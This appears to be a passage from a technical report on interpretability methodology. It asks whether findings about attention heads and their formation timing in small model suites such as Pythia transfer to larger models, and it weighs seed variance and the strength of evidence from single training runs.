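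Differences in architecture and optimiser can matter as much as size. Changing the order of two components prevented the late decline in a 14M model, and weight decay made attention heads more consistent between seeds. A model with the same number of parameters as a Pythia model can therefore be a poor match for it.

### Checking a claim from a small suite

Before applying a result from a small suite to a larger model, it helps to answer these questions:

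1. Does the effect hold, grow or shrink with size? A trend over several sizes is better evidence than a result at one. Existing results point in different directions, since the types of head in one well-studied circuit were similar across Pythia sizes, but universal neurons were rarer in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small, and heads in the middle layers were less stable in deeper models.
2. Can the small model do the task at all? If it can't, the missing circuit may only mean that the model is too small to show the behaviour.
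3. Did anyone test the larger model on more than one seed?
4. Were the models at comparable stages of training, and did they share an architecture and a learning-rate schedule?

When a large model has been trained with only one seed, its late checkpoints can give some idea of which test scores would change with a new one. Heineman and colleagues found that the tests that varied most between seeds at 1B also tended to vary most between the last checkpoints of one run (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Late checkpoints don't show whether the position of an internal component would change, because a head in layer 5 will probably still be there a few thousand steps later, even if another seed would have put it in layer 8.

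Trott's claim that previous-token heads form at around training step 1,000 holds at all four model sizes tested, up to 410M parameters. Every run at these small sizes developed such a head.

The claim has less support above 410M. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads form early in most Pythia models up to 2.8B. This fits the claim, since induction heads normally rely on previous-token heads, but the evidence is indirect and comes from one run per size. The timing could also depend on Pythia's batch size or learning-rate schedule. For a newer model, it would be safer to predict that a previous-token head will form early in training than to give an exact step.

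One run of a 7B model could be strong evidence against the claim but only weak evidence for it. If at least 95% of runs develop such a head by 2 billion tokens, a single run will lack one at that point at most 5% of the time. But if the run has one, the threshold used for the smaller suites rules out only the possibility that fewer than 5% of runs develop it by then.

The 1B models from Heineman and colleagues would allow a stronger test if their early checkpoints are available. These models have ten different sets of starting weights, so if a head formed on time in all ten runs, it would probably form in at least 74% of such runs. If the timing differed from Pythia's, either the larger size or the different training recipe could be the cause. Repeating the test on smaller DataDecide models, which have the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the 1B models, would help separate the effects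 of size and recipe.
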